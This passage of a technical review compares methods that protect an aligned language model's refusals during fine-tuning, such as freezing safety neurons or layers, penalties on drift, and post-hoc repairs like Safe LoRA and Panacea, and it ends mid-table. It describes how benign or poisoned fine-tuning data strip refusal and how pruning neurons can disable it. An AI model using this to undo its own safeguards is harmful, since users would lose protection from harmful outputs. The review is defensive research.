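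About 77% of Llama-2's safety neurons were in attention. This seems to conflict with the transplants by Zong and colleagues, in which feed-forward networks restored far more refusals than attention did. But the two kinds of neuron are hard to compare because their scores are in different units. For speed, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues score an attention neuron by how much it changes the attention weights and a feed-forward neuron by how much it changes the layer's output.

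Their first training method, SN-Tune, updates only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. Kim and colleagues mistakenly describe it as freezing those neurons. A second version, RSN-Tune, skips safety neurons that are also important for processing Wikipedia text, on the theory that later fine-tuning will disturb them. Both methods are applied before ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after training on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

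| Model | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before GSM8K | 0% | 36% |
| Original, after GSM8K | 41% | 79% |
| SN-Tune, after GSM8K | 38% | 72% |
| RSN-Tune, after GSM8K | 26% | 41% |

Strengthening all the safety neurons did little to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. Mistral answered none of the direct harmful requests after SN-Tune, but 72% of them after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Leaving out the shared neurons helped much more. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within two points of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. These results support the idea that refusal lasts better when it relies on parts of the network that the new task does not need. But the protection was far from complete, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to a shortage of safety neurons that are not shared.

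The initial damage is surprisingly large, given that Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K usually changed compliance by only a few points. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use keywords to identify successful attacks. The usual version of that test counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so a model that had learned to answer everything like a math problem would look harmful even when its replies were useless. The differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages, as long as the methods did not also change the style of the replies.

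### Why the conclusions differ

The studies protected different parts of their models and fine-tuned on different data, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether protecting a small part of a model preserves refusal.

The amount of training explains some of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing does not prevent the loss of refusal, but in their experiment it more than halved that loss after ten examples. A study that stopped at ten examples would have reported that freezing works. The NC State researchers' conclusion that freezing preserves a model's safety could therefore be true for the fine-tuning they tried but false for longer training or more damaging data.

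It probably also matters whether a method freezes individual weights, whole layers or directions. Freezing scattered weights leaves every layer partly trainable, so fine-tuning can adjust the neighbors of a frozen weight to cancel its effect. SPPFT prevents this within its band of layers by freezing them whole, and WSR-Tune limits it by freezing directions. With either method, other layers can still change how the model responds to the protected part.

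Some evidence also suggests that refusal can move within a network. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) proposes a training method, ABS-Align, that freezes a model's safety neurons and then gradually removes them, starting with the most important, while fine-tuning continues. This is meant to make the rest of the network learn to refuse, so that an attacker can't disable refusal by removing a few neurons. Removing only the neurons identified at the start was enough to make such attacks ineffective. If training can build refusal outside its original location, it can plausibly build compliance there too, as Wei and colleagues suspect.

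The selected units also depend on the data used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues ran each of several searches with ten different sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of units selected in all ten runs divided by the number selected in at least one. The last column gives the overlap after removing units that also matter for ordinary requests. The ranges cover different choices of how many weights to select.

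| Method, on Llama-2-7B-chat | Overlap | Overlap without shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights ranked by the effect of removal on the loss | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Weights ranked by size times typical input | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Safety neurons (rows or columns) | 0.62 | 0.16 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, however, because it counts a unit as shared only if every search finds it. Suppose a true region has 100 units, and each of ten searches finds a random 95 of them and adds five wrong ones. About 60 units would appear in all ten searches and about 150 in at least one, so the overlap would be only 0.40. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of almost zero. The overlaps in the middle column are therefore compatible with a real common region that each search finds imperfectly.

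The results in the last column are more troubling for freezing. Users would most like to freeze the units that serve only refusal, because freezing them interferes least with learning the new task, but these units are also the hardest to identify consistently. Someone who freezes the units found with one collection of harmful requests will probably miss units that another collection would have selected. Freezing every unit that any of the collections selects would reduce that risk but leave less of the model free to learn.

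## Constraining updates at selected layers

Freezing a layer blocks every change to it, including many that probably have nothing to do with refusal. A constraint limits only the changes that seem likely to weaken refusal, usually by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows as the model moves in an unwanted direction.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies such a penalty at selected layers. The researchers fine-tuned 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, each with a long worked solution. On 300 harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on problems from the same collection did not raise the rate in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5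 model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, so the penalty has been tried on only two models.

### Choosing layers by how far they drift

The method selects layers where fine-tuning changed the hidden states of harmful prompts more than those of harmless ones. It measures the change with linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). The experimenters run the same prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and collect the hidden states at one layer in two matrices, X and Y. Each row is a prompt, and each column is shifted to have mean zero. Then

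CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if rotating and uniformly rescaling one set of hidden states gives the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The drift at a layer is 1 − CKA, and the quantity used to choose layers is

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

At layer 23 of the 3B model, for example, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. The drifts (1 − CKA) are 0.181 and 0.080, so their ratio r is about 2.3.

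The ratio peaked in layers 20–26 of the 3B model's 36 layers and in layers 15–19 of the 7B model's 28, counting from 0. LARF uses a very different measurement, scaling single layers and counting refusals, but it also selected a layer in this range, layer 18, for the same 7B model.

The ratio alone does not identify these bands. Layers 2–6 of the 3B model have ratios of about 2, which Zhu and colleagues reasonably dismiss because the drift there is tiny. That argument is weaker for the 7B model, where layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 have higher ratios than layer 19, which is in the chosen band. Their drift on harmful prompts (0.06 to 0.09) is smaller than the band's (0.15 to 0.24) but not negligible. The procedure also requires a model that has already lost some of its tendency to refuse, so the user must fine-tune once without protection before fine-tuning again with it.

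### The safety-direction penalty

Within the chosen layers, the penalty limits movement along a single direction. To find it, Zhu and colleagues paired 520 harmful requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant answer, and ran both versions through the original model. At each layer, the mean hidden state for refusals minus the mean for compliant answers, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction s(ℓ). The displacement of a fine-tuned model is

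d(ℓ) = (h_tuned(ℓ) − h_original(ℓ)) · s(ℓ),

which is negative when the hidden state has moved toward compliance. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + γ · (1/|M|) Σ d(ℓ)²,

where the sum runs over the set M of chosen layers and γ is the penalty weight, 0.5 in the main experiments. Each training step runs the same reasoning example with the LoRA update switched on and off to get the two hidden states. Harmful prompts are needed to find the direction, but the training data contain none.

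The penalty therefore limits displacement on reasoning problems, although the aim is to limit it on harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues argue that limiting one also limits the other because the same LoRA update applies to every input, but an update can change the output for one input and not for another. For example, an update with weights (0, 1) adds nothing for the input (1, 0) but adds 1 for the input (0, 1). Their measurements are more convincing. On harmful prompts, the mean displacement in the 7B model's band went from −7.08 without the penalty to +0.05 with it.

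### What the penalty weight does

A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the task would benefit most if the model moved by 2 along the protected direction and by 3 along an unrelated one. If p and q are the actual movements, let the loss be

(p − 2)² + (q − 3)² + γp².

Before training, p and q are both 0 and the task loss is 13. The total loss is lowest at q = 3 and p = 2/(1 + γ).

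| Penalty weight γ | Movement along the protected direction | Remaining task loss | Share of the possible task improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 3.24 | 75% |
| Direction frozen | 0.00 | 4.00 | 69% |

Halving how far the selected layers' weights move during fine-tuning loses 8% of the improvement, and freezing them loses a further 23%. Constraining the layers is therefore better than freezing them only if the model still refuses harmful requests after some movement.

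The example assumes that the model can learn the task only by moving the penalized layer. Suppose instead that moving an unpenalized layer by a distance r has the same effect, so that task performance and the weakening of refusal both depend on p + r. The loss (p + r − 2)² + γp² is then lowest at p = 0 and r = 2 for any positive γ. The model learns the task fully, the penalty is zero, and refusal weakens as much as it would if the penalty were removed.

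### How well the penalty worked

Something like this happened in the 3B model. In the table, SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and penalized layers | Harmful rate | SafetyBench accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before fine-tuning | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% |
| 3B, no penalty | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
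| 3B, layers 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% | 26.8% |
| 3B, layers 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% |
| 7B, no penalty | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| 7B, layers 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% |
| 7B, layers 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% | 29.9% |

In the 7B model, penalizing the original band was enough. In the 3B model, the penalty nearly eliminated displacement in layers 20–26, but the layers above them moved as far as before and the harmful rate barely fell. Zhu and colleagues then extended the penalty to 14 layers, all with a ratio above 1, and the harmful rate returned to its original level. Extending the 7B penalty to layers with a ratio below 1 made that model less safe. They conclude that the penalty should be limited to layers with a ratio above 1.

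The evidence for that boundary is thin because each configuration is a single training run. Varying the penalty weight in the 3B model gave harmful rates of 7.7% at 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be the worst, so runs probably differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the settings. The two comparisons that support the boundary show differences of 8 to 9 points. A matched control and repeated runs would have helped.

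The penalty's effect on task performance is also uncertain. GPQA accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with the final penalty than without it, but on 448 questions that difference could be chance. Unrestricted fine-tuning had hardly improved the models' reasoning scores, so there was little learning for the penalty to prevent.

The harmful rate also makes the 3B model's recovery look better than it was. Of the 270 replies counted as refusals, only 89 were ordinary refusals. The other 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those contained some harmful content before they broke off. The 7B model recovered differently. It wrote out its reasoning in 60% of its replies to harmful requests without the penalty and in 18% with it. The replies that did contain reasoning were about as likely to be harmful as before (39% and 42%), so the penalty worked mostly by stopping the model from using its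 new style of answering on these requests.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes at every layer, before and after fine-tuning. One classified prompts as harmful or harmless, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.98. The other used only harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. Its accuracy fell to chance at every layer after fine-tuning.

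If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, a probe that always predicts refusal is 80% accurate, so chance here is 80% rather than 50%. The second probe did no better than this. The 3B model still refused about 80% of the requests, so the refusal rate itself did not fall to "the random-chance level", contrary to the paper's introduction.

The second probe had only a small advantage over the constant guess to lose. At layer 18 of the original 3B model, where it first beat that guess, it scored 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts in 300. The decline may also have occurred because the fine-tuned models often reason at length before answering. That reasoning comes after the token where the probe takes its measurement, and it may determine whether the models comply.

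The first probe's result is much firmer, and it matches what Cao and colleagues found in 138 fine-tuned models. The models' replies also support it. Of the harmful replies that contained reasoning, 67% mentioned a safety or ethical concern and then complied. Since models still recognize harm after fine-tuning without protection, the step from recognition to refusal is the one that needs protecting. A search for the layers where harmful and harmless prompts separate, like the first step of SPPFT, may find the layers where the model recognizes harm but miss later ones where it turns that recognition into refusal.

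### Preparing layers before fine-tuning

Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) modifies the training that teaches a model to refuse, before any fine-tuning. It adds small, deliberately damaging perturbations to the hidden states so that the model learns to keep refusing even when later fine-tuning shifts those states.

Targeted Vaccine, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), perturbs only selected layers, which also saves memory. It favors layers where harmful data produce a large gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient scores of the layers ranked second to fifth were nearly the same.

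### Constraining directions in weight space

Other methods do not select particular layers. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a base model's weights from the aligned model's and call the result the alignment direction. During fine-tuning, they penalize the part of each weight update that is orthogonal to this direction. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 35.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.9% of the time with AsFT, averaged over four tasks. Average task performance rose from 63.1% to 65.6%.

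The reason for choosing this direction is less convincing than the result. Yang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost orthogonally to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Both values are close to zero, and with millions of weights, almost any update is nearly orthogonal to a given direction, including the updates that teach the task. The penalty may therefore work mostly by slowing learning in general. Lisa, which limits how far all the weights move and also trains on safety data, reduced the share of unsafe answers to 10.8% in the same test.

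As a control, they penalized movement along the alignment direction and saw no benefit. But penalizing one direction restricts updates far less than penalizing all the others, so this doesn't show that the alignment direction is special. Penalizing movement orthogonal to a random direction would be a fairer test.

Kim and colleagues retested AsFT on harmless task data and found that it impeded learning of the task in several models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered average attack success from 20.8% to 5.3%, but accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems also fell, from 41.2% to 19.7%. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 36.6%. But in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 4 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and safety was almost unchanged.

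The paper's own method, WSR-Tune, freezes directions instead of individual weights. It gave a better balance in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 6.9% attack success and 39.0% accuracy. Freezing the same share of ordinary weights gave 9.2% and 40.4%. Freezing directions therefore improved safety by only about 2 points, versus 19 points in the earlier comparison on a different safety-tuned Llama-2. The size of the benefit seems to depend on the starting model.

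### Constraining output tokens

A refusal usually begins within the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training acts mainly on those first tokens. Its constrained fine-tuning keeps the fine-tuned model's probabilities for early tokens close to the aligned model's and lets the probabilities for later tokens change more.

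In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) select tokens by identity instead of position. They had an aligned model answer harmful requests and compared its probability for each possible next token with the base model's. The 50 tokens with the largest average increase include "I", "cannot" and "but". Their method, PACT, penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens at every position in the answer.

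PACT was compared with three other defenses, including Safe LoRA, which corrects the weight update after training. The comparison used GSM8K data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Each table cell gives the share of HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe answer, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.0% / 56.6% | 9.5% / 73.4% | 0.0% / 73.5% |
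| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5% / 81.7% | 87.0% / 75.6% | 86.0% / 75.7% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 80.0% / 56.0% | 78.5% / 77.6% | 42.5% / 78.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 44.5% / 73.7% | 9.0% / 72.9% | 57.0% / 78.7% |
| AsFT | 48.0% / 80.5% | 95.0% / 78.1% | 87.0% / 73.6% |
| PACT | 29.5% / 80.9% | 0.0% / 75.8% | 14.5% / 79.8% |

PACT gave the safest model in all three cases, with no obvious loss in task performance. The older methods' results varied widely between models. AsFT gave no protection in Llama-3.1-8B, although Kim and colleagues found that it lowered attack success and halved task accuracy in the same model. Both groups used AsFT as a baseline, but with different training data and settings, and its penalty can evidently be too weak in one setup and too strong in another.

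The choice of tokens explains only part of PACT's success. On AG News, a news classification task, Wang, Shi and colleagues started with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and added one component at a time. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered the HarmBench rate from 73.0% to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the aligned model's input. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the aligned model is continuing text that already complies, which weakens its tendency to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the aligned model makes without the request in its input.

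These tests provide little evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data. When the AG News data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was little increase for any method to prevent.

### Updating the constraint during training

All these constraints depend on measurements made before the protected training begins, which may go out of date as the model changes. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats its measurement every 16 training steps. It has the model answer 50 harmful prompts, scores the answers with Llama Guard 3, and estimates which weight changes would raise the score. It keeps the 32 strongest components of the estimated change to each weight matrix, takes a small step toward safety along them, and then continues training on the task.

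During task training, it leaves any part of an update that helps safety alone. If an update would move the weights along a component by a harmful amount c, ASCENT replaces c with

c / (1 + λw²),

where w is the component's importance and λ the penalty weight. With λ = 1 and w = 0.8, for instance, a movement of −0.50 shrinks to −0.30. The squared importances in a matrix add up to 1, so at λ = 1, the value in the experiments, the constraint never removes more than half of a harmful movement.

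The training data were harmless. The table shows the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks, averaged over four tasks and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and ASCENT changed only its attention weights. SPA, one of the baselines, freezes individual weights that matter for safety.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 24.8% |
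| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.2% |
| SPA | 29.3% |
| ASCENT, components computed once | 12.0% |
| ASCENT, components recomputed | 7.8% |

Recomputing the components helped, but components computed once gave most of the benefit. After 16 steps, the new components still had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the old ones in every model and task. The structure that ASCENT protects therefore changes slowly, at least over the 80 steps of these runs. Choosing in advance what to protect is reasonable in short training.

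ASCENT also made the models safer than they were originally, which would not be expected from a method that only preserves refusal. Because ASCENT receives a fresh safety signal throughout training, comparing it with SPA is not entirely fair. To address this, Qi, Wang and colleagues ran a control that took the same safety steps on the same schedule but left the task updates unconstrained. The control had an attack success rate of 18.6%, and its task performance was 6.6 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas full ASCENT's was 0.9 points higher. It is hard to see why the constraint would improve task performance this much, since it only shrinks parts of the task update.

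These studies did not measure over-refusal, which matters more for ASCENT than for the other methods because ASCENT pushes the model toward safer answers. They also did not compare their constraints with freezing a whole band of layers. The closest comparison is SPA, which prevented about two fifths of the rise in attack success that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

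## Restoring selected layers after fine-tuning

Freezing requires choosing the layers before fine-tuning. Restoration happens afterwards, so the provider can compare the weights of the aligned and fine-tuned models and restore the layers that changed most, even if they are not next to each other.

Removing the whole fine-tuning update restores the original aligned model and its refusals, but loses the gains on the new task. A crude compromise is to multiply the entire update by a number between 0 and 1. Choosing which layers to restore is worthwhile only if it preserves more task performance than this uniform scaling does at the same refusal rate.

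### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed the repair that most later ones extend or compare themselves with. It needs no data and no further training, only the aligned model and its base model. For each weight matrix, it computes

V = W_aligned − W_base,

the same difference that AsFT uses during training. V contains everything that alignment changed, including how the model holds a conversation, so it doesn't isolate safety.

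Let ΔW be the LoRA update to that matrix after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA computes a second version of it, CΔW, where

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying by C favors the parts of the update that change the matrix's output in the same directions as alignment did. Safe LoRA then treats ΔW and CΔW as two long vectors and takes their cosine similarity. If it is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

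Papers on these repairs call the update to one matrix a "LoRA layer", so their layer counts don't refer to transformer layers. Hsu and colleagues adapted two attention matrices in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, for a total of 64 updates. For this model, they recommend replacing about 11% of the updates, or seven.

### A 2×2 example

Suppose alignment changed a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.05). V has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.05), so alignment mostly changed the first output. ‖V‖ is about 0.5, and C has rows of about (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.005). The table shows the results of applying C to two possible updates, with τ = 0.35.

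| | Update that mostly changes the second output | Update that mostly changes the first output |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of ΔW | (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.1) |
| Rows of CΔW | (0.05, 0.05), (0.0025, 0.0025) | (0.25, 0.25), (0.0005, 0.0005) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Result | CΔW replaces ΔW | ΔW stays |

The replacement in the left column is only a tenth the size of the original update, so in this case the repair nearly deletes the update. The replacement's size depends partly on how far alignment moved the weights, which is an incidental effect of the formula. If alignment had moved them twice as far in the same directions, C and the replacement would both be twice as large.

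C is a faster substitute for the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. When V is invertible, the exact projection is the identity matrix, so it would leave both updates in the table unchanged. The difference between two large, square trained matrices is usually invertible too, so the exact projection should have no effect on them in a real model either.

Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the method works. After they trained Llama-2 on harmful examples alone, its mean harmfulness score was 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The exact version of the method lowered this to 1.18 and the fast version to 1.055. Numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix might explain the exact version's result. In any case, the paper's explanation, that the method projects updates onto a safety-related subspace, doesn't explain why the method works.

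### How well Safe LoRA works

The most informative test used 1,000 dialogue-summarization examples mixed with 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, judged by keywords, and how closely its summaries match the reference summaries (ROUGE-1).

| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Summary score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | 3.0% | 34.0% |
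| Fine-tuned | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 20.6% | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then Safe LoRA | 10.3% | 49.0% |

Safe LoRA undid most of the damage and lowered the task score by less than one point. Llama-3 required replacing more of the updates, about 35%. Adding a few safety examples to the training data worked about as well here, with Llama-2 failing to refuse 10.3% of harmful requests and Llama-3 failing to refuse 8.5%. But when the researchers trained Llama-2 on about 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples, it failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 80% with added safety data, and 7% after Safe LoRA.

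The results for purely harmful training data are less informative because the researchers replaced every update, and deleting all the updates would have had the same effect. Llama-2 returned to exactly its original rate of 3.03%, with almost its original score for general helpfulness.

Other groups have had less success with the method. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues applied it to three chat models after fine-tuning them on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. On average, 43.5% of answers were harmful without the method and 44.5% with it. The threshold has to suit the model and the data, and a low one can leave nearly every update in place.

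### Merging with a safe model

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, kept Safe LoRA's similarity test but changed what happens to the updates that fail it. They trained a second LoRA on harmful requests with safe answers, and replaced each failing update with the weighted average

α·ΔW_task + (1 − α)·ΔW_safe.

With α = 0.7, for instance, a weight that task training raised by 0.10 and safety training lowered by 0.10 ends up 0.04 higher. The safe update doesn't depend on the task, so a provider can train it once and reuse it for every customer. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the method merged 28 updates in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in the two Qwen models.

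The fine-tuning data were harmless GSM8K mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% / 22.7% | 27.8% / 27.4% | 10.2% / 26.2% | 7.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% / 73.8% | 28.3% / 78.2% | 15.1% / 77.9% | 8.8% / 78.5% |
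| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% / 58.4% | 25.3% / 70.1% | 22.3% / 74.4% | 8.2% / 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% / 54.6% | 22.1% / 77.0% | 19.4% / 78.1% | 10.1% / 78.4% |

Fine-tuning on PubMedQA medical questions gave similar results. Averaged over the four models, unsafe answers fell from 20.6% to 9.2%, and task accuracy did not drop.

Three of the four models in the table were safer after SafeMERGE than before fine-tuning, so the method adds safety training as well as restoring what was lost. Much of its advantage over Safe LoRA seems to come from the safety data. On GSM8K, the average unsafe rate was 16.8% with Safe LoRA, 11.6% when the researchers just mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and 8.7% with SafeMERGE. General knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed, but neither measure would reveal over-refusal.

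### Deleting updates

In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) went further and deleted the most suspect updates, the ten with the largest distance ‖ΔW − PΔW‖, where P is the exact projection. If V were invertible, this distance would be zero apart from rounding error, so the experiments may have used an approximation to P.

They also subtract the average distance over all updates from each distance, rescale by the spread, and call the result E-DIEM. These adjustments are the same for every update, so they don't change the ranking. The paper still reports slightly better results for E-DIEM than for an older version of the adjustment (6.92% against 7.03% attack success in Llama-2). Both versions should select the same ten updates in that model, so the difference is probably noise.

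The next table shows results from fine-tuning on dialogue summarization with harmful examples mixed in. Each cell gives attack success, then the summary score. Ao and colleagues tried both deleting the ten updates and replacing them with their projected versions. Comparing the two shows whether what remains of the updates after projection is worth keeping.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Ten updates projected | Ten updates deleted |
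|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.3% / 31.0% | 8.6% / 29.2% | 6.7% / 31.1% | 6.9% / 30.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% / 35.4% | 9.4% / 36.0% | 9.1% / 36.9% | 8.9% / 37.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.5% / 30.9% | 9.4% / 29.3% | 6.2% / 30.5% | 5.7% / 31.1% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.5% / 32.6% | 33.6% / 33.7% | 29.7% / 33.3% | 25.6% / 34.3% |

Deleting the updates worked at least as well as projecting them in three of the four models, and it preserved as much task performance. This would be expected if projection already removes most of an update, as in the 2×2 example. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on harmless Alpaca data, deletion lowered the attack success rate from 25.2% to 4.6%.

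The smaller differences deserve some caution. In Llama-2, deleting 5, 10, 15 and 20 updates gave attack success rates of 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6%. Deleting all of them would restore the original model, which scored 5.2%, so there is no obvious reason for 20 deletions to be worse than five. One of the paper's harmfulness scores is also 0.79, below the scale's minimum of 1.

### Patching the damaged parts of a layer

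Replacing a whole update also discards what it contributed to the task. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, tried to avoid this by overwriting only the parts of an update that matter for safety. They call individual entries of the LoRA matrices neurons, which is yet another meaning of the word. The method has four steps:

1. Build a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. The aligned model had two rounds of safety training, and the reference continues in the direction of the second round by a further 90%. If that round raised a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, the reference uses 0.39.
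2. Find the 20% of entries that contribute most to safe answers.
3. In each layer, compute the cosine similarity between these entries in the fine-tuned model and in the reference.
4. Select up to about half of the layers at random, with the least similar ones most likely to be chosen, and overwrite their safety entries with the reference values.

Five percent of the training examples were harmful. SST-2 is a set of movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG News is the news classification task from the PACT experiments. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, followed by task accuracy.

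| Model and task | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 56.6% / 94.8% | 52.1% / 94.0% | 20.4% / 95.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 55.7% / 88.8% | 48.5% / 75.7% | 19.7% / 87.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 53.2% / 51.0% | 45.0% / 27.2% | 15.4% / 55.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, SST-2 | 56.3% / 96.0% | 49.6% / 95.6% | 36.4% / 96.1% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 53.1% / 95.2% | 36.7% / 94.2% | 18.4% / 95.5% |

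NLSR did better than Safe LoRA on both measures in every case, but 15% to 36% of the answers were still harmful. The researchers had aligned these models themselves with a few thousand examples, so the results may not hold for chat models with far more safety training.

The choice of reference model matters more than the restoration itself. When Yi and colleagues used patches from the ordinary aligned model, the harmful share was 44.4% on AG News and 41.5% on GSM8K. Patches from the safer reference lowered these figures to 29.9% and 25.1%. Returning the entries to their aligned values therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement over the fine-tuned models in the table. The 29.9% and 25.1% are about ten points higher than the table's results for the same tasks, although the settings appear to be the same. The random choice of layers could be one reason.

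### Adding a perturbation

Panacea changes every layer, though by different amounts. At each step of fine-tuning, it computes ∇h, the gradient of the loss on a separate collection of harmful requests with harmful answers. Moving the weights in this direction makes such answers less probable. The perturbation is

ε = ρ·∇h / ‖∇h‖,

so its overall length is always ρ. With ρ = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) gives a perturbation of (0.6, 0.8). Training also includes a small extra term that favors weights from which this perturbation raises the harmful loss a lot. When training ends, the provider adds the last ε to the weights.

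The idea came from an experiment in which Wang, Huang and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a fine-tuned Llama-2 and found that the model gave fewer harmful answers. But the strongest noise also broke the model, lowering its GSM8K accuracy to 0.7%.

The optimized perturbation did far less damage. These are the results for the three chat models that Safe LoRA did not help, again with harmful answers first and GSM8K accuracy second.

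| Model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.2% / 20.0% | 46.8% / 20.5% | 35.7% / 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 54.4% / 77.0% | 56.8% / 76.3% | 15.6% / 80.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 28.9% / 67.2% | 29.9% / 67.5% | 19.8% / 66.1% |

The benefit was large in Gemma and modest in the other two models, and it came almost entirely from adding the perturbation at the end. In a Llama-2 model that the researchers had aligned themselves, 45.8% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.3% after Panacea's training without the perturbation, and 20.1% with it.

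### Retraining two layers and switching the repair on when needed

SLDR, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, selects the layers with the highest and lowest signed scores, as described earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are layers 13 and 12. After the customer fine-tunes the model, the provider attaches a new LoRA update to these two layers only and trains it on 100 harmful requests with safe answers.

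The repaired layers are not always active. For each incoming prompt, SLDR takes the hidden state at the last token after the highest-scoring layer and compares it with the hidden states of known harmful and harmless prompts:

S = mean similarity to the harmful prompts − mean similarity to the harmless prompts.

If S is above 0, the fine-tuned model answers with the repair switched on. Otherwise, it answers without the repair. For example, if the two means are 0.62 and 0.55, S is 0.07 and the repair is switched on.

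The first row of the table averages results across five training sets, with between 0% and 20% harmful data in each. The other rows use training data that is 10% harmful. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary fine-tuning to the result with SLDR.

| Model and task | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
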